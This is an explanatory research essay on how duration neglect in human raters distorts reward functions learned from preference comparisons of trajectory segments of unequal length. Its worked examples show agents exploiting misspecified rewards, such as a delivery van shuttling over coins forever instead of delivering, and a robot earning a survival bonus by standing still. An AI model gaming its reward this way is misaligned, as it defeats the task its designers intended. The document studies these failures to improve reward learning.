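# Duration neglect and human comparisons of trajectory segments of unequal length

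## Comparing two stretches of behaviour of different length

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by scoring each of its actions and adjusting it to make the total score as high as possible. The rule that produces the scores is the reward function. This rule is easy to write down for many games but not for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, so researchers often learn it from people. A person watches two recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A computer then fits a reward function to hundreds or thousands of these choices. This method is called preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

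Fitting a reward function in this way requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is that they add up the value of everything they see, so a good stretch of behaviour counts twice as much if it lasts twice as long. But psychologists have found that when people look back on pleasant and painful episodes, the length of the episode hardly matters to them, an effect called duration neglect. If it also holds for people who judge agents, the usual assumption is wrong whenever the two stretches differ in length.

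### From choices to a reward function

Each recording is a segment, a stretch of behaviour made of successive steps. At each step, the agent acts in one situation and arrives in the next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines the length of a segment as the number of these transitions. A reward function assigns each transition a number, the per-step reward, and the sum of these rewards over the segment is its partial return.

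A preference model connects partial returns with human choices. It is a formula for the probability that a rater prefers one segment to another. The standard one, which this account calls the summing model, is

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(R₁ − R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two partial returns and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train neural networks on video games and simulated robots. The formula follows the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a general method for turning paired comparisons into scores, and they liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

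Suppose segment 1 has three steps with rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and segment 2 has three steps with rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The partial returns are 2 and 1, a difference of 1, and logistic(1) is about 0.73, so a rater who follows the model picks segment 1 about 73 times in 100. The order of the steps makes no difference. Christiano and colleagues note that this amounts to treating the rater as indifferent about when things happen within the clip.

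The per-step rewards are unknown at the start, so the computer begins with a guess and uses it to calculate the probability of each rater's choice. The penalty for a choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked segment 1 and 1.31 if the rater picked segment 2. The computer then fits the rewards by changing them until the total penalty is as small as possible.

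A rater's choice is a single judgment on a whole segment, and the preference model only loosely determines how that judgment is spread over the steps. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, point out that very different step values can have the same sum and so fit the same choice equally well. Much of what the learned reward function will contain therefore depends on the assumption that the step values add up.

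### What a summing rater and a duration-neglecting rater would choose

The summing model predicts that raters will tend to prefer the longer of two segments if every step in both is equally good, and the shorter if every step is equally bad. If a simulated robot walks well and each step is worth 0.2, ten steps make a partial return of 2 and twenty steps make 4, so the model predicts that raters choose the longer segment with probability logistic(2), or 0.88. If the robot stumbles and each step is worth −0.2, the partial returns are −2 and −4, and the predicted probability of choosing the longer segment falls to 0.12.

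A rater who neglects duration would call each of these pairs a tie, because the two clips differ only in length. The robot walks equally well in both good clips and equally badly in both bad ones.

The mismatch is greater when the long segment is slightly worse per step than when the two segments tie. If the long segment has twenty steps at 0.15 and the short one has ten at 0.2, the sums are 3 and 2, and the summing model gives the long segment a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Someone who judges by the typical quality of the walking picks the short one.

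### Temporal integration and weighted averaging

*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) makes the psychological side of this contrast precise by comparing two models of retrospective judgement. One model, temporal integration, plots how good or bad each moment feels against time and takes the area under the curve as the value of the episode. Partial return is the same quantity, summed over discrete steps.

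There is a good argument for integrating. If the difference between suffering nine painful daily injections and suffering seven is just the pain of the eighth and ninth, then total suffering is the sum of the pain from each injection. The principle behind this argument is temporal monotonicity, which holds that adding bad moments makes an episode worse and adding good moments makes it better. Fredrickson and Kahneman write that this has "the force of a logical principle", but it is a claim about how people ought to evaluate episodes, while their paper is about how people actually evaluate them.

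Weighted averaging is the rival model. It gives every moment a weight, and the weights add up to one however long the episode is, so any weight an extra moment receives is taken from the others. Adding a moment that is bad, but less bad than the rest, therefore raises the average and makes the longer ordeal rate as better, which violates temporal monotonicity. Fredrickson and Kahneman favour an extreme version in which most moments have no weight and a few remembered "snapshots" determine the whole judgement. Below, "averaging model" means any preference model that judges a segment by the mean value of its steps, or of a few of them.

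They define duration neglect as duration having little or no *independent* effect on the later evaluation. If an unpleasant film becomes harder to bear as it goes on, even someone who averages its moments will rate the longer version worse, because the added moments are worse. A correlation between length and judgement therefore does not show that people are summing the moments. Testing for that requires holding the quality of the moments fixed and seeing whether length still makes a difference, which their experiments with film clips try to do. The same caution applies to agents, because a robot has more chances to fall during a longer walk.

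Under the peak-end rule, people judge an episode by its most intense moment and its last one. The other moments and the episode's length have very little effect.

A 1992 experiment by Varey and Kahneman, described by Fredrickson and Kahneman, illustrates the rule. People read a series of discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that another person had supposedly given every five minutes while, for example, standing in an awkward position or listening to a loud drill. They then judged how bad the whole episode had been. People reliably judged the series 2-5-8-4 less aversive than 2-5-8, even though it added five minutes of discomfort at the end.

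The values add up to 15 for the short series and 19 for the long one, so a rater who sums them should find the long one clearly worse. By the plain mean, the short series is slightly worse, at 5 against 4.75. By peak and end, it is much worse, because its peak and end are both 8, while the long series ends at 4. Across all the episodes, which lasted from 15 to 35 minutes, the unweighted combination of peak and end accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the judgements, and duration accounted for a further 3 per cent.

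These raters judged someone else's episode from a record, as a person comparing segments does. But their record was a handful of numbers, which made it easy to focus on the highest and the last, whereas a video of a walking robot has no such obvious peak.

### Why clips of equal length hide the conflict

If both segments have L steps, each partial return is L times the mean reward of its steps, so a rater who sums rewards and a rater who averages them rank every pair in the same order. Multiplying all rewards by the positive constant L also does not change which behaviour is best. A peak-end rater can still disagree with a summing rater about two clips of equal length, but only because they weight moments differently. Choices between clips of equal length therefore carry no information on whether raters count duration.

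Most preference data on simulated control compares clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of clips lasting between one and two seconds, and both clips in a pair had the same number of steps. They also changed the tasks. Many standard environments end an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies, but the researchers "removed all variable-length episodes", as they report in the appendix. A robot that fell received a penalty and carried on, and the game-playing agents got no signal when they lost a life. The researchers made these changes for a reason unrelated to psychology: an ending that depends on behaviour reveals what the task is about, and they wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance.

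Later work still assumes that the two segments are equally long. Knox and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and *UBP2* (2026) writes the summed formula for segments "each of length L". Taranovic and colleagues also use segments of one fixed length. They explain that people's preferences over long trajectories are hard to elicit reliably, so the segments should be short enough to compare consistently and long enough to show behaviour that unfolds over time.

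*SP3O* (2026) treats the choice of segment length as a budget problem. If raters can view N steps in total, segments of length L yield N/(2L) pairs. With very short segments, the rater has to guess what a single action will lead to, and the error from that guess does not go away. Long segments yield few pairs, so the estimates become noisy. Christiano and colleagues had met the same trade-off in practice, finding longer clips more informative per clip but less informative per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, while beyond a certain length the time they needed grew roughly linearly with clip length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which this was true. In both cases, the experimenter chooses a single length for both segments in every pair.

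Equal segment length is a convention of data collection that the mathematics does not require. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a logistic choice model for two partial trajectories with separate lengths, T and T′, and adds the value expected after the last step to each segment's summed reward. The convention also hides a second difficulty, because a constant added to the reward of every step cancels between two segments only when they are equally long.

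### Where the lengths differ

Unequal lengths are common outside the standard set-up. The simplest case is an episode that ends early. Knox and colleagues built a delivery task in which a van moves around a grid, and the episode ends when the van reaches its destination or hits a sheep. Their segments are normally three moves long, but some end after one or two. They remark that one can treat such a segment as shorter, or as a full segment in which the van spends the remaining moves in a final state, where it earns no reward.

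The two descriptions are equivalent for a rater who sums, because adding zeros doesn't change a sum, but not for a rater who averages. Two moves at −1 each have a mean of −1, and adding a third move worth 0 raises the mean to about −0.67. So we can't say what an averaging rater would choose until we decide whether the time after the ending is part of the segment.

Written answers are the second case. A language model may reply to the same question in two sentences or two pages, and raters compare the replies at their original lengths.

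Software agents are language models that carry out a task by issuing commands and reading the results. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents, totalling more than 63,000 steps, or about 35 a run. In half of the 1,184 runs that failed, the agent had made the decisive mistake by step 7 and was past recovery by around step 12. The steps after that continue the same failure. Suppose one agent gives up at step 15 and another, having made the same mistake, continues to step 60. If every step after the mistake is equally bad, then under the summing model the second run is several times worse. A rater who considers only how the agent worked, or whether it completed the task, may see no difference.

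*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of paired runs by tool-using agents. The runs have between 2 and 64 turns, with a mean of 10.6. Language models supplied the preference labels. Two human annotators then judged a sample of 291 pairs and agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the type of task). The designers took care that length would not indicate which run was preferred, so preferred and rejected runs have similar average lengths in most categories. Where the agent has to recover from an error, for example, the averages are 4,545 and 4,462 tokens. The exception is requests that the agent should refuse, where preferred runs average 1,219 tokens and rejected ones 2,233, presumably because a good refusal comes early and leaves little more to do.

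### Steps, seconds and tokens

"Length" has meant three things so far. In the summing model, it is the number of steps. In the psychology experiments, it is the seconds or minutes that subjects lived through or read about. For text, it is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

On video, steps are easy to convert to seconds within one task, but the conversion differs between tasks. The robot clips of Christiano and colleagues all lasted 1.5 seconds, which was 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot; in the Atari games, 25 steps took 1.7 seconds. Playing a clip at half speed doubles the viewing time but doesn't change the partial return. In Varey and Kahneman's experiment, reading about a 35-minute ordeal took hardly longer than reading about a 15-minute one. The readers' neglect of a duration they had been told about doesn't show that they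 would neglect one they had to sit through.

With software agents, even steps vary in length. Zhao and colleagues define a step as one turn of the agent, with one piece of reasoning and one action. The action may be a one-line command or the writing of a long file. Raters can read every line or skip to the result, so neither the number of steps nor the number of tokens determines how long they spend reading.

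In the best-known applications to language models, as Knox and colleagues observe, the whole reply counts as a segment of length one. The logistic formula therefore treats replies of 80 and 800 tokens as equally long. Each reply has a single score, with nothing to sum, so if longer replies score higher, it is because the reward model has learned to score them higher.

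## What a summing reward model learns from raters who ignore length

Suppose that two reward functions differ only in that one gives every step c more than the other. This difference is a constant shift. It raises the partial return of a segment of L steps by c × L, so under the summing model the probability of preferring segment 1 becomes

logistic((R₁ − R₂) + c(L₁ − L₂))

The number inside the outer brackets is the log-odds of the choice. Log-odds of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 50, 73 and 88 per cent. If the two segments are equally long, L₁ − L₂ is zero and c drops out. If one has twenty steps and the other ten, c moves the log-odds by 10c. Only comparisons between segments of unequal length therefore determine c, and its value depends on how the raters treat length.

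### Why the constant matters

When clips have equal length, the comparisons do not determine c, so its value depends on accident or habit. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero because the data left the position of the rewards "underdetermined". Other researchers squash the reward network's output into a fixed range or penalise large weights. Knox and colleagues complain that the papers do not discuss the assumptions about the task behind these choices.

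This does no harm if every episode runs for the same number of steps, because c then adds the same amount whatever the agent does. It does harm when episodes can end at different times. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that crosses a grid to a goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step. A route of 5 steps has a return of −5 and a route of 15 steps has a return of −15, so the agent should take the shorter route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes these returns to 5 and 15. An agent that never reaches the goal gets an even higher return, so the best policy is to avoid the goal. Yet both reward functions predict the same choices between clips of equal length, so they cannot be distinguished using such comparisons, however many are collected.

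Rescaling rewards to a mean of zero doesn't solve this. The average step then has a reward of zero, so an agent doing better than average gains by staying in the episode and one doing worse gains by ending it, regardless of the task's goal.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if raters follow the summing model exactly and compare segments of every length an unlimited number of times, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur, including any constant added to all rewards. The proof allows comparisons with an empty segment, whose reward is zero. If raters prefer a particular step to the empty segment 73 times in 100, the log-odds are about 1, and so is that step's reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise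 in people's choices, and they leave the study of raters who depart from the assumed model to later work.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises each segment's mean by c, whatever the segment's length, so the difference between two means stays the same. The choices of a rater who averages therefore carry no information about c, even when the lengths differ. The same is true of a peak-end rater, since the peak and the end both rise by c. A summing model fitted to these choices still gives c a definite value, because c changes the difference between two sums when the lengths differ. That value comes from how the rater judges segments, not from what the rater thinks of any step.

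### The missing steps count as zero

A summing model that compares a ten-step segment with a twenty-step one in effect pads the shorter segment with ten steps of zero reward, because adding zeros doesn't change a sum.

This reading is reasonable for an episode that really ended, and Knox and colleagues use it to determine c. They include segments that end early and fix the reward at zero in the "absorbing state", where the agent stays after the ending. A constant shift of the other rewards would then change the predicted choices. They tested the effect on 100 randomly generated grid worlds with simulated raters. Without the early endings, the summing model led to near-optimal behaviour less often in these tests and also performed poorly on their human data.

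They call this fix imperfect. It adds knowledge about the task that the preferences do not contain, and people may not value the time after an ending at zero. If finishing one job frees the agent for another, an early finish is worth more than the fix assumes.

The reading is harder to defend when the experimenter simply cut the clip after ten steps, because nothing in the robot's behavior ended there. The rater can sensibly suppose that the robot kept walking in the same way, so clips of ten and twenty good steps are evidence of the same thing. Calling them a tie need not be a mistake about value. Under the summing model, though, a tie can only mean that the rewards for the ten extra steps add up to zero.

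The repair for equal-length data works only if the raters take length into account. In the simulations, the summing model was trained on choices from raters who also summed. If the raters ignored length, the same early-ending segments would still determine c, but give it the wrong value.

### Ties and shrinking rewards

The examples from here on use round numbers chosen for illustration. Good-20 is a segment of twenty equally good steps, bad-10 is a segment of ten equally bad steps, and so on. The raters ignore length entirely. They prefer good-10 to bad-10 with log-odds 2, and they split evenly between good-20 and good-10 and between bad-20 and bad-10. The fit is the same whether half the raters pick each segment or all of them answer "equally good", because Christiano and colleagues count that answer as half a vote for each segment.

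The choices between good-10 and bad-10 imply that ten good steps are worth 2 more than ten bad ones, or 0.2 more per step, but they don't determine the reward for either kind of step. If the only other comparisons in the data are between good-20 and good-10, an even split means that ten additional good steps are worth nothing, so the model fits the data perfectly with rewards of 0 for a good step and −0.2 for a bad one. If the only other comparisons are instead between bad-20 and bad-10, the model fits perfectly with rewards of 0 for a bad step and 0.2 for a good one.

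The two reward functions differ by a constant 0.2 per step, which changes the agent's incentives in a task where it can end the episode. If the reward for a good step is 0, the agent gains nothing by continuing to walk well and does better to stop than to stumble. If the reward is 0.2, it gains by walking well for as long as it can, and stumbling is no worse than stopping. The raters' opinions were the same in both cases, and only the choice of which clips to cut to unequal lengths differed. Because pairs of equal length carry no information about c, a few dozen unequal pairs among thousands of equal ones would be enough to determine its value.

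When the data contain ties of both kinds, the rewards cannot satisfy all the choices. The ties require good and bad steps both to be worth zero, while the preference for good-10 over bad-10 requires a gap between them. The fit is a compromise. By symmetry, it gives a good step some value r and a bad step −r. From good-10 against bad-10 alone, 20r = 2, so r = 0.1. With the three comparisons equally frequent, the total penalty is smallest where

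logistic(10r) + logistic(20r) = 0.5 + logistic(2)

The left side adds the model's predictions for a tied pair and for good-10 against bad-10, and the right side adds the raters' actual choice rates. The solution is r ≈ 0.054, just over half of 0.1. The fitted model is wrong about every pair. For example, it predicts that 63 per cent of raters prefer good-20 to good-10, when only half do, and that 75 per cent prefer good-10 to bad-10, when 88 per cent do. If each kind of tie is ten times as frequent as the comparison of good with bad, r falls to about 0.013.

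Shrinkage alone is fairly harmless, since changing the scale of the rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) makes a related point about learning rewards from people's actions rather than their choices. According to the paper, the standard model of a noisily rational person tolerates any error in its temperature, the parameter for how random the person's actions are, and a wrong temperature amounts to a wrong scale.

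The scale of the learned reward matters when it is combined with another reward term. Suppose an engineer adds a hand-written penalty of 0.08 per step for the energy the motors use. At r = 0.1, good walking gets a net reward of 0.02 per step, but at r = 0.054 it gets −0.026, so the robot does better to stop. Rewards can also shrink unevenly. If the ties involve only some kinds of behaviour, the rewards for those kinds shrink most, and the agent will undervalue them compared with the rest.

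### The lost cost of time

Many tasks are worth doing quickly, so each step should have a negative reward, s. Suppose one clip shows an agent reaching a goal worth G in 5 steps and another shows it reaching the same goal in 15. The summed rewards are G + 5s and G + 15s, so the log-odds in favour of the quick run are −10s. A rater who looks only at whether the agent reached the goal calls it a tie, and the summing model then estimates s as exactly zero. If the true value of s is −1, the log-odds should have been 10, meaning that raters would almost always prefer the quick run.

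If the raters care a little about speed and choose the quick run 73 times in 100, the log-odds are about 1 and the fitted penalty is 0.1 per step. The penalty has the right sign but is ten times too small, and in some tasks that error is enough to change what the agent does.

In the delivery task of Knox and colleagues, for example, a van loses 1 for each move on ordinary road, earns 50 at the destination, and earns 1 whenever it enters a cell with a coin. The coins stay in place when collected. Driving from plain road onto a coin earns 0 and driving back earns −1, so a round trip loses 1. If the reward model learns a penalty of 0.1 per move instead of 1, and learns everything else correctly, the same round trip earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After 63 round trips, the van has earned more than the 50 for a delivery, so it gets a higher return by never delivering.

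Discounting offers some protection. Most reinforcement learning multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below one for each step of delay, so arriving early is worth more even if steps are free. At a factor of 0.99, shuttling forever is worth about 40 and a delivery five moves away about 47, so the van delivers. At 0.999, the factor Knox and colleagues used in this task, shuttling is worth about 400, so the van keeps shuttling. The protection depends on the discount factor, which the experimenter picks for other reasons (Knox and colleagues chose theirs to make the computation converge), and not on anything the raters expressed.

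### When quality and length go together

In the examples so far, the segments differed in length but were equally good. In real data, length and quality tend to be correlated, and the direction depends on the task. A robot that walks well stays up for longer, so good recordings of walking are long, whereas an agent that is good at reaching a goal gets there sooner, so good recordings of that task are short.

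Suppose raters prefer a good 20-step segment of the walking robot to a poor 10-step one with log-odds 1, because the walking is better. A flat bonus of 0.1 per step, regardless of quality, fits their choices perfectly, since 20 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.1 = 1. For the goal-reaching agent, suppose they prefer a good 10-step segment to a poor 20-step one with the same log-odds. A flat penalty of 0.1 per step, again regardless of quality, now fits perfectly, since −1 − (−2) = 1.

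An agent trained on the flat bonus will prolong the episode by any means. A walking robot trained this way may look successful because it has to stay upright to keep collecting the bonus, but it would collect just as much by standing still. An agent trained on the flat penalty will end the episode as fast as possible. This may look efficient as long as reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. In the delivery task, hitting a sheep also ends it, so the van would head for the goal or a sheep, whichever was nearer.

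These flat rewards are not the only perfect fits, and the computer need not find them. For good-20 against poor-10, a reward of 0.05 for good steps and 0 for poor ones fits equally well. Adding pairs of equal length narrows the choice. Raters who judge only quality should also prefer good-10 to poor-10 with log-odds 1, so a good step must be worth 0.1 more than a poor one. Combined with good-20 against poor-10, this leaves only one solution, with good steps worth 0 and poor steps −0.1. Combined with good-10 against poor-20, it makes good steps worth 0.1 and poor steps 0.

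In both cases the model assigns zero reward to the extra steps of the longer segment, as it did with the ties. The walking robot's rewards are now never positive, whereas before it received a flat bonus. The goal-reaching agent's rewards are now never negative, whereas before it received a flat penalty, and it can now gain reward by lingering near the goal. Better evidence about quality has reversed the model's error about time. Balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected segments, as the designers of Wang and colleagues' test set did, removes the correlation between length and quality but does not make the raters take length into account.

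### What agents do with a bonus or a penalty

Researchers have already run experiments on agents with a wrong constant in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In the adversarial version, a network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for steps that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's probability that a step came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Both implicitly assign zero reward to the time after an episode ends.

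In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) worked through a tiny task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the positive reward and a fully trained discriminator, those two steps earn about 0.30 and 0.48, while a step back from the second state to the first earns almost nothing. The expert's route has a discounted return of 0.77. An agent that steps back once and repeats the first move before finishing gets 1.06, so it outscores the expert by taking longer.

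Their most telling experiment used the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They froze an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward and the reward contained no information about the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, from this survival bonus alone. On a robot arm that had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, the positive reward hurt performance, and the agent failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

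*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias, and recommends rewards that can take either sign. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that this isn't always enough. Early in training, the discriminator easily detects a clumsy agent, so even these rewards are mostly negative, and agents learn to finish early instead of imitating. They addressed this by also learning a reward for the absorbing state. The equivalent for preference data would be to ask raters how they value the time after an ending instead of assuming it is worth zero.

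The constant in these experiments came from a formula, not human judgments, so they show how an agent responds to a wrong constant but not how often duration neglect produces one. They do suggest a way to check for a wrong constant. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair in which the agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Each step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending does well when steps are worth −1 and badly when they are worth +1, so a good score on only one task is little evidence that the algorithm learned the right reward. A learned reward function for walking robots would need a similar check in a task where stopping is correct.

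### Partial neglect and matched lengths

People may ignore length only partly. We can describe this simply by dividing the sum of a segment's step values by its length raised to a power a. This gives the sum when a = 0 and the mean when a = 1. For values in between, a longer good segment is better than a shorter one, but by less than the summing model assumes. The table repeats the example of the three equally frequent comparisons for different values of a, keeping the log-odds of good-10 over bad-10 at 2.

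| Power a | Raters who prefer good-20 to good-10 | Fitted value of a good step | Model's prediction for good-20 over good-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 73% | 0.100 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 66% | 0.085 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.072 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 55% | 0.062 | 65% |
| 1 (mean) | 50% | 0.054 | 63% |

The error grows gradually with neglect here, partly because the example is symmetrical. With only good segments of unequal length in the data, raters at a = 0.5 would lead the model to assign about 0.04 to a good step and −0.16 to a bad one, so the constant would already be more than half of the way to its value under complete neglect.

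If the two segments in each pair are equally long but some pairs are longer than others, c cancels in every pair, so nothing pushes the agent towards or away from ending. Only the scale of the learned reward is wrong. If raters prefer good behaviour to bad with log-odds of 2 at any length, the implied reward gap is 0.2 per step for ten-step segments and 0.1 for twenty-step segments. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the fitted gap is about 0.13, which is too small for the short pairs and too large for the long ones.

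Training a summing reward model on raters who ignore length is harmless as long as clip length is unrelated to content. If the clips about falling all have twenty steps and the clips about speed all have ten, the learned reward will give falling half the weight it should have relative to speed. A model that averages over steps would avoid this problem with raters who ignore length, but not with raters who sum.

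### How much a wrong model of the rater matters

The examples above have two or three kinds of clip and no other source of error, so they show the direction of the bias better than its size. Published analyses of reward learning under a wrong model of the person disagree somewhat about how serious the problem is. Most of them concern rewards inferred from demonstrations.

*Human irrationality* (2021) supports the pessimistic view. It compares learning that knows which kind of irrationality a simulated person has with learning that assumes ordinary noisy rationality. The wrong assumption hurt learning much more than changing the kind of irrationality did. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far ahead for them to consider, and the learner concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse. Duration neglect would be similar, because the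 rater's choices are orderly and informative but the learner interprets them using the wrong rule.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a more hopeful result. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Strong log-concavity means roughly that the probability of the observed behaviour falls off steadily as the reward parameters move away from their best values. The paper also proves that a very small error in the model can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the reward, but that proof needs a stronger assumption, that the person's behaviour deviates at exactly the actions in the data.

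This reassuring result probably does not extend to the constant. Adding c to every reward does not change an averaging rater's choices, so the assumption fails there. The result may well carry over to comparisons for differences between kinds of step, because those differences do affect the rater's choices.

The analysis closest to the present problem is by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Their simulated raters judged segments by regret, meaning how far the actions fell short of the best available, while the learner assumed they judged by summed reward. They found that whether the agent ends the episode depends on the best loop, the most rewarding way to leave a state and return to it. If the rewards around that loop have a positive sum, an agent that doesn't discount will never finish. If even the best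 loop has a negative sum, the agent will end the episode.

They tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, comparing an agent that summed the learned scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total score correctly predicted which would do better. They conclude that the wrong assumption is not ruinous on average, but that it often biases the agent arbitrarily toward seeking or avoiding termination.

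Raters who average may be harder for a summing model to learn from than raters who judge by regret. Under regret, the best action in any state scores exactly zero, so a perfect fit has no loop with a positive sum and keeps the best behaviour of the original task. Averaging does not fix the zero point in this way, so its position depends on the pairs of unequal length.

The other way to close the gap is to train the raters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to judge segments by a chosen rule, such as the sum of rewards, and people followed it closely. When asked to apply their training in a new domain, they failed to conform to one of the rules, perhaps because the training had tired them. The two segments in each pair were always the same length, so the experiments don't show whether people can learn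 to take duration into account.

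## Other models of how length enters a comparison

A rater may call ten steps and twenty steps of good walking a tie for reasons other than duration neglect. The rater may have looked for mistakes and found none in either clip, or may expect both robots to keep walking equally well afterwards. Other raters may favour the longer clip regardless of what it shows. All of these raters would judge only some pairs of clips differently from a rater who neglects duration.

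### Counting mistakes: the regret model

Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge a segment by its regret, its shortfall from the best available actions. The exact definition uses two quantities. V\*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from situation s if it acts as well as possible from then on. Q\*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a segment adds up the gaps between them:

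regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

The probability of preferring segment 1 is logistic(regret₂ − regret₁), so raters tend to choose the segment with less regret.

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal on a grid and gets a reward of −1 for each move. One segment shows two moves towards the goal and another shows two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the summing model predicts a tie. The moves towards the goal have no regret. Each move away wastes one step and adds another to the journey back, so the two moves have a total regret of 4. The regret model therefore gives the first segment a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

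If each action has only one possible outcome, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and regret is V\*(start) − [R + V\*(end)], where R is the partial return.

Knox and colleagues apply the model to pairs of equal length, but the formula works unchanged for unequal ones. A flawless segment has zero regret at any length, so good-20 and good-10 tie if good walking is the best the robot can do. If a good step is worth 0.2, a bad one −0.2, and stumbling does no lasting harm, each bad step adds 0.4 to the regret. Bad-20 then has a regret of 8 and bad-10 a regret of 4, so the model predicts that raters will strongly prefer the shorter clip.

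The regret model predicts a tie between the good clips only if the walking in them is the best possible. If the best possible walking is worth 0.3 per step, walking worth 0.2 has a regret of 0.1 per step, and the model predicts that raters prefer good-10 to good-20 with log-odds 1. The summing model predicts the opposite preference, with log-odds 2. Under the regret model, extra steps lower a segment's score unless they are the best possible, in which case they leave it unchanged.

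The main difficulty is that raters have to know what the best action was, and *SP3O* argues that they often won't. Regret is also laborious to work out, which may be why people trained by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could apply summing in a new domain but not regret. Knox and colleagues accept that the model suits raters less well when they lack expertise. But a rater can spot a blunder without knowing the best move. Knox and colleagues designed their delivery task so that bad driving was easy to see and the best route hard to find, and regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

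Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, defend regret by arguing that people judge unfinished behaviour by imagining how it will continue and what the agent could have done instead. Their formula replaces Q\*(s, a) with the value of the action given how the agent will actually behave afterwards. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) also argues that a regret model must account for the agent's actual behaviour, because otherwise the learner treats differences between agents as chance.

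With this change, the prediction about flawless segments no longer holds. Suppose the agent will later make one mistake that lowers its total reward by 1. Every correct step before it then has a regret of 1, so twenty correct steps have twice the regret of ten. A rater seems unlikely to count one future mistake twenty times, so the original formula better describes how people treat length.

### Adding the value of the last state: bootstrapped return

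Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a score that covers unequal lengths from the start:

bootstrapped return = R + V(end)

V(end) is the rater's estimate of the reward to come after the final state. It need not be correct or assume that the agent will act as well as possible. The score goes into the usual logistic formula.

Suppose a goal worth 50 is ten moves away and each move costs 1. A segment with the first two moves of the shortest route has a partial return of −2. Eight moves remain, so its final state is worth 50 − 8 = 42 and its score is −2 + 42 = 40. A segment with the first six moves has a partial return of −6 and a final state worth 46, so its score is also 40. Every segment that starts at the same place and follows the shortest route gets this score, because each move lowers the partial return by 1 and raises the value of the final state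 by 1. The summing model uses only the partial returns, −2 and −6, and predicts that raters will choose the shorter segment 98 times in 100.

Marklund and Van Roy use an example of this kind against the regret model. A robot can take one step to the left edge of a grid or two steps towards a treasure. Most people would prefer the two steps, but someone who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer the single step. A learner that uses the regret model and the true layout will infer that the left edge is rewarding. A learner that uses bootstrapped return can attribute the choice to a mistaken V and still recover the right reward.

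A walking robot has no goal, so the score depends on what the rater expects after the clip. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and each clip begins at its start. A rater who expects good walking after every clip gives good-10 and good-20 the same score, 100 × 0.2 = 20. Bad-10 gets −2 + 90 × 0.2 = 16, and bad-20 gets −4 + 80 × 0.2 = 12. The rater therefore has no preference between the good clips and prefers the shorter bad clip, as the regret model predicts.

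A rater who expects each robot to keep behaving as it did at the end of its clip gives both good clips 20 and both bad clips −20. This rater counts every step in full but makes the same choices as someone who ignores length. The expectation is natural. *SP3O* defends a similar model by arguing that raters need only estimate how well the policy they are watching will do in future, which they can do by extrapolating from what they see.

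A pessimistic rater may even prefer the longer bad clip. If the rater expects the robot to fall after the clip and lose 0.5 per step from then on, bad-10 scores −47 and bad-20 scores −44, because the robot loses less reward by stumbling for ten more steps than by spending them on the ground.

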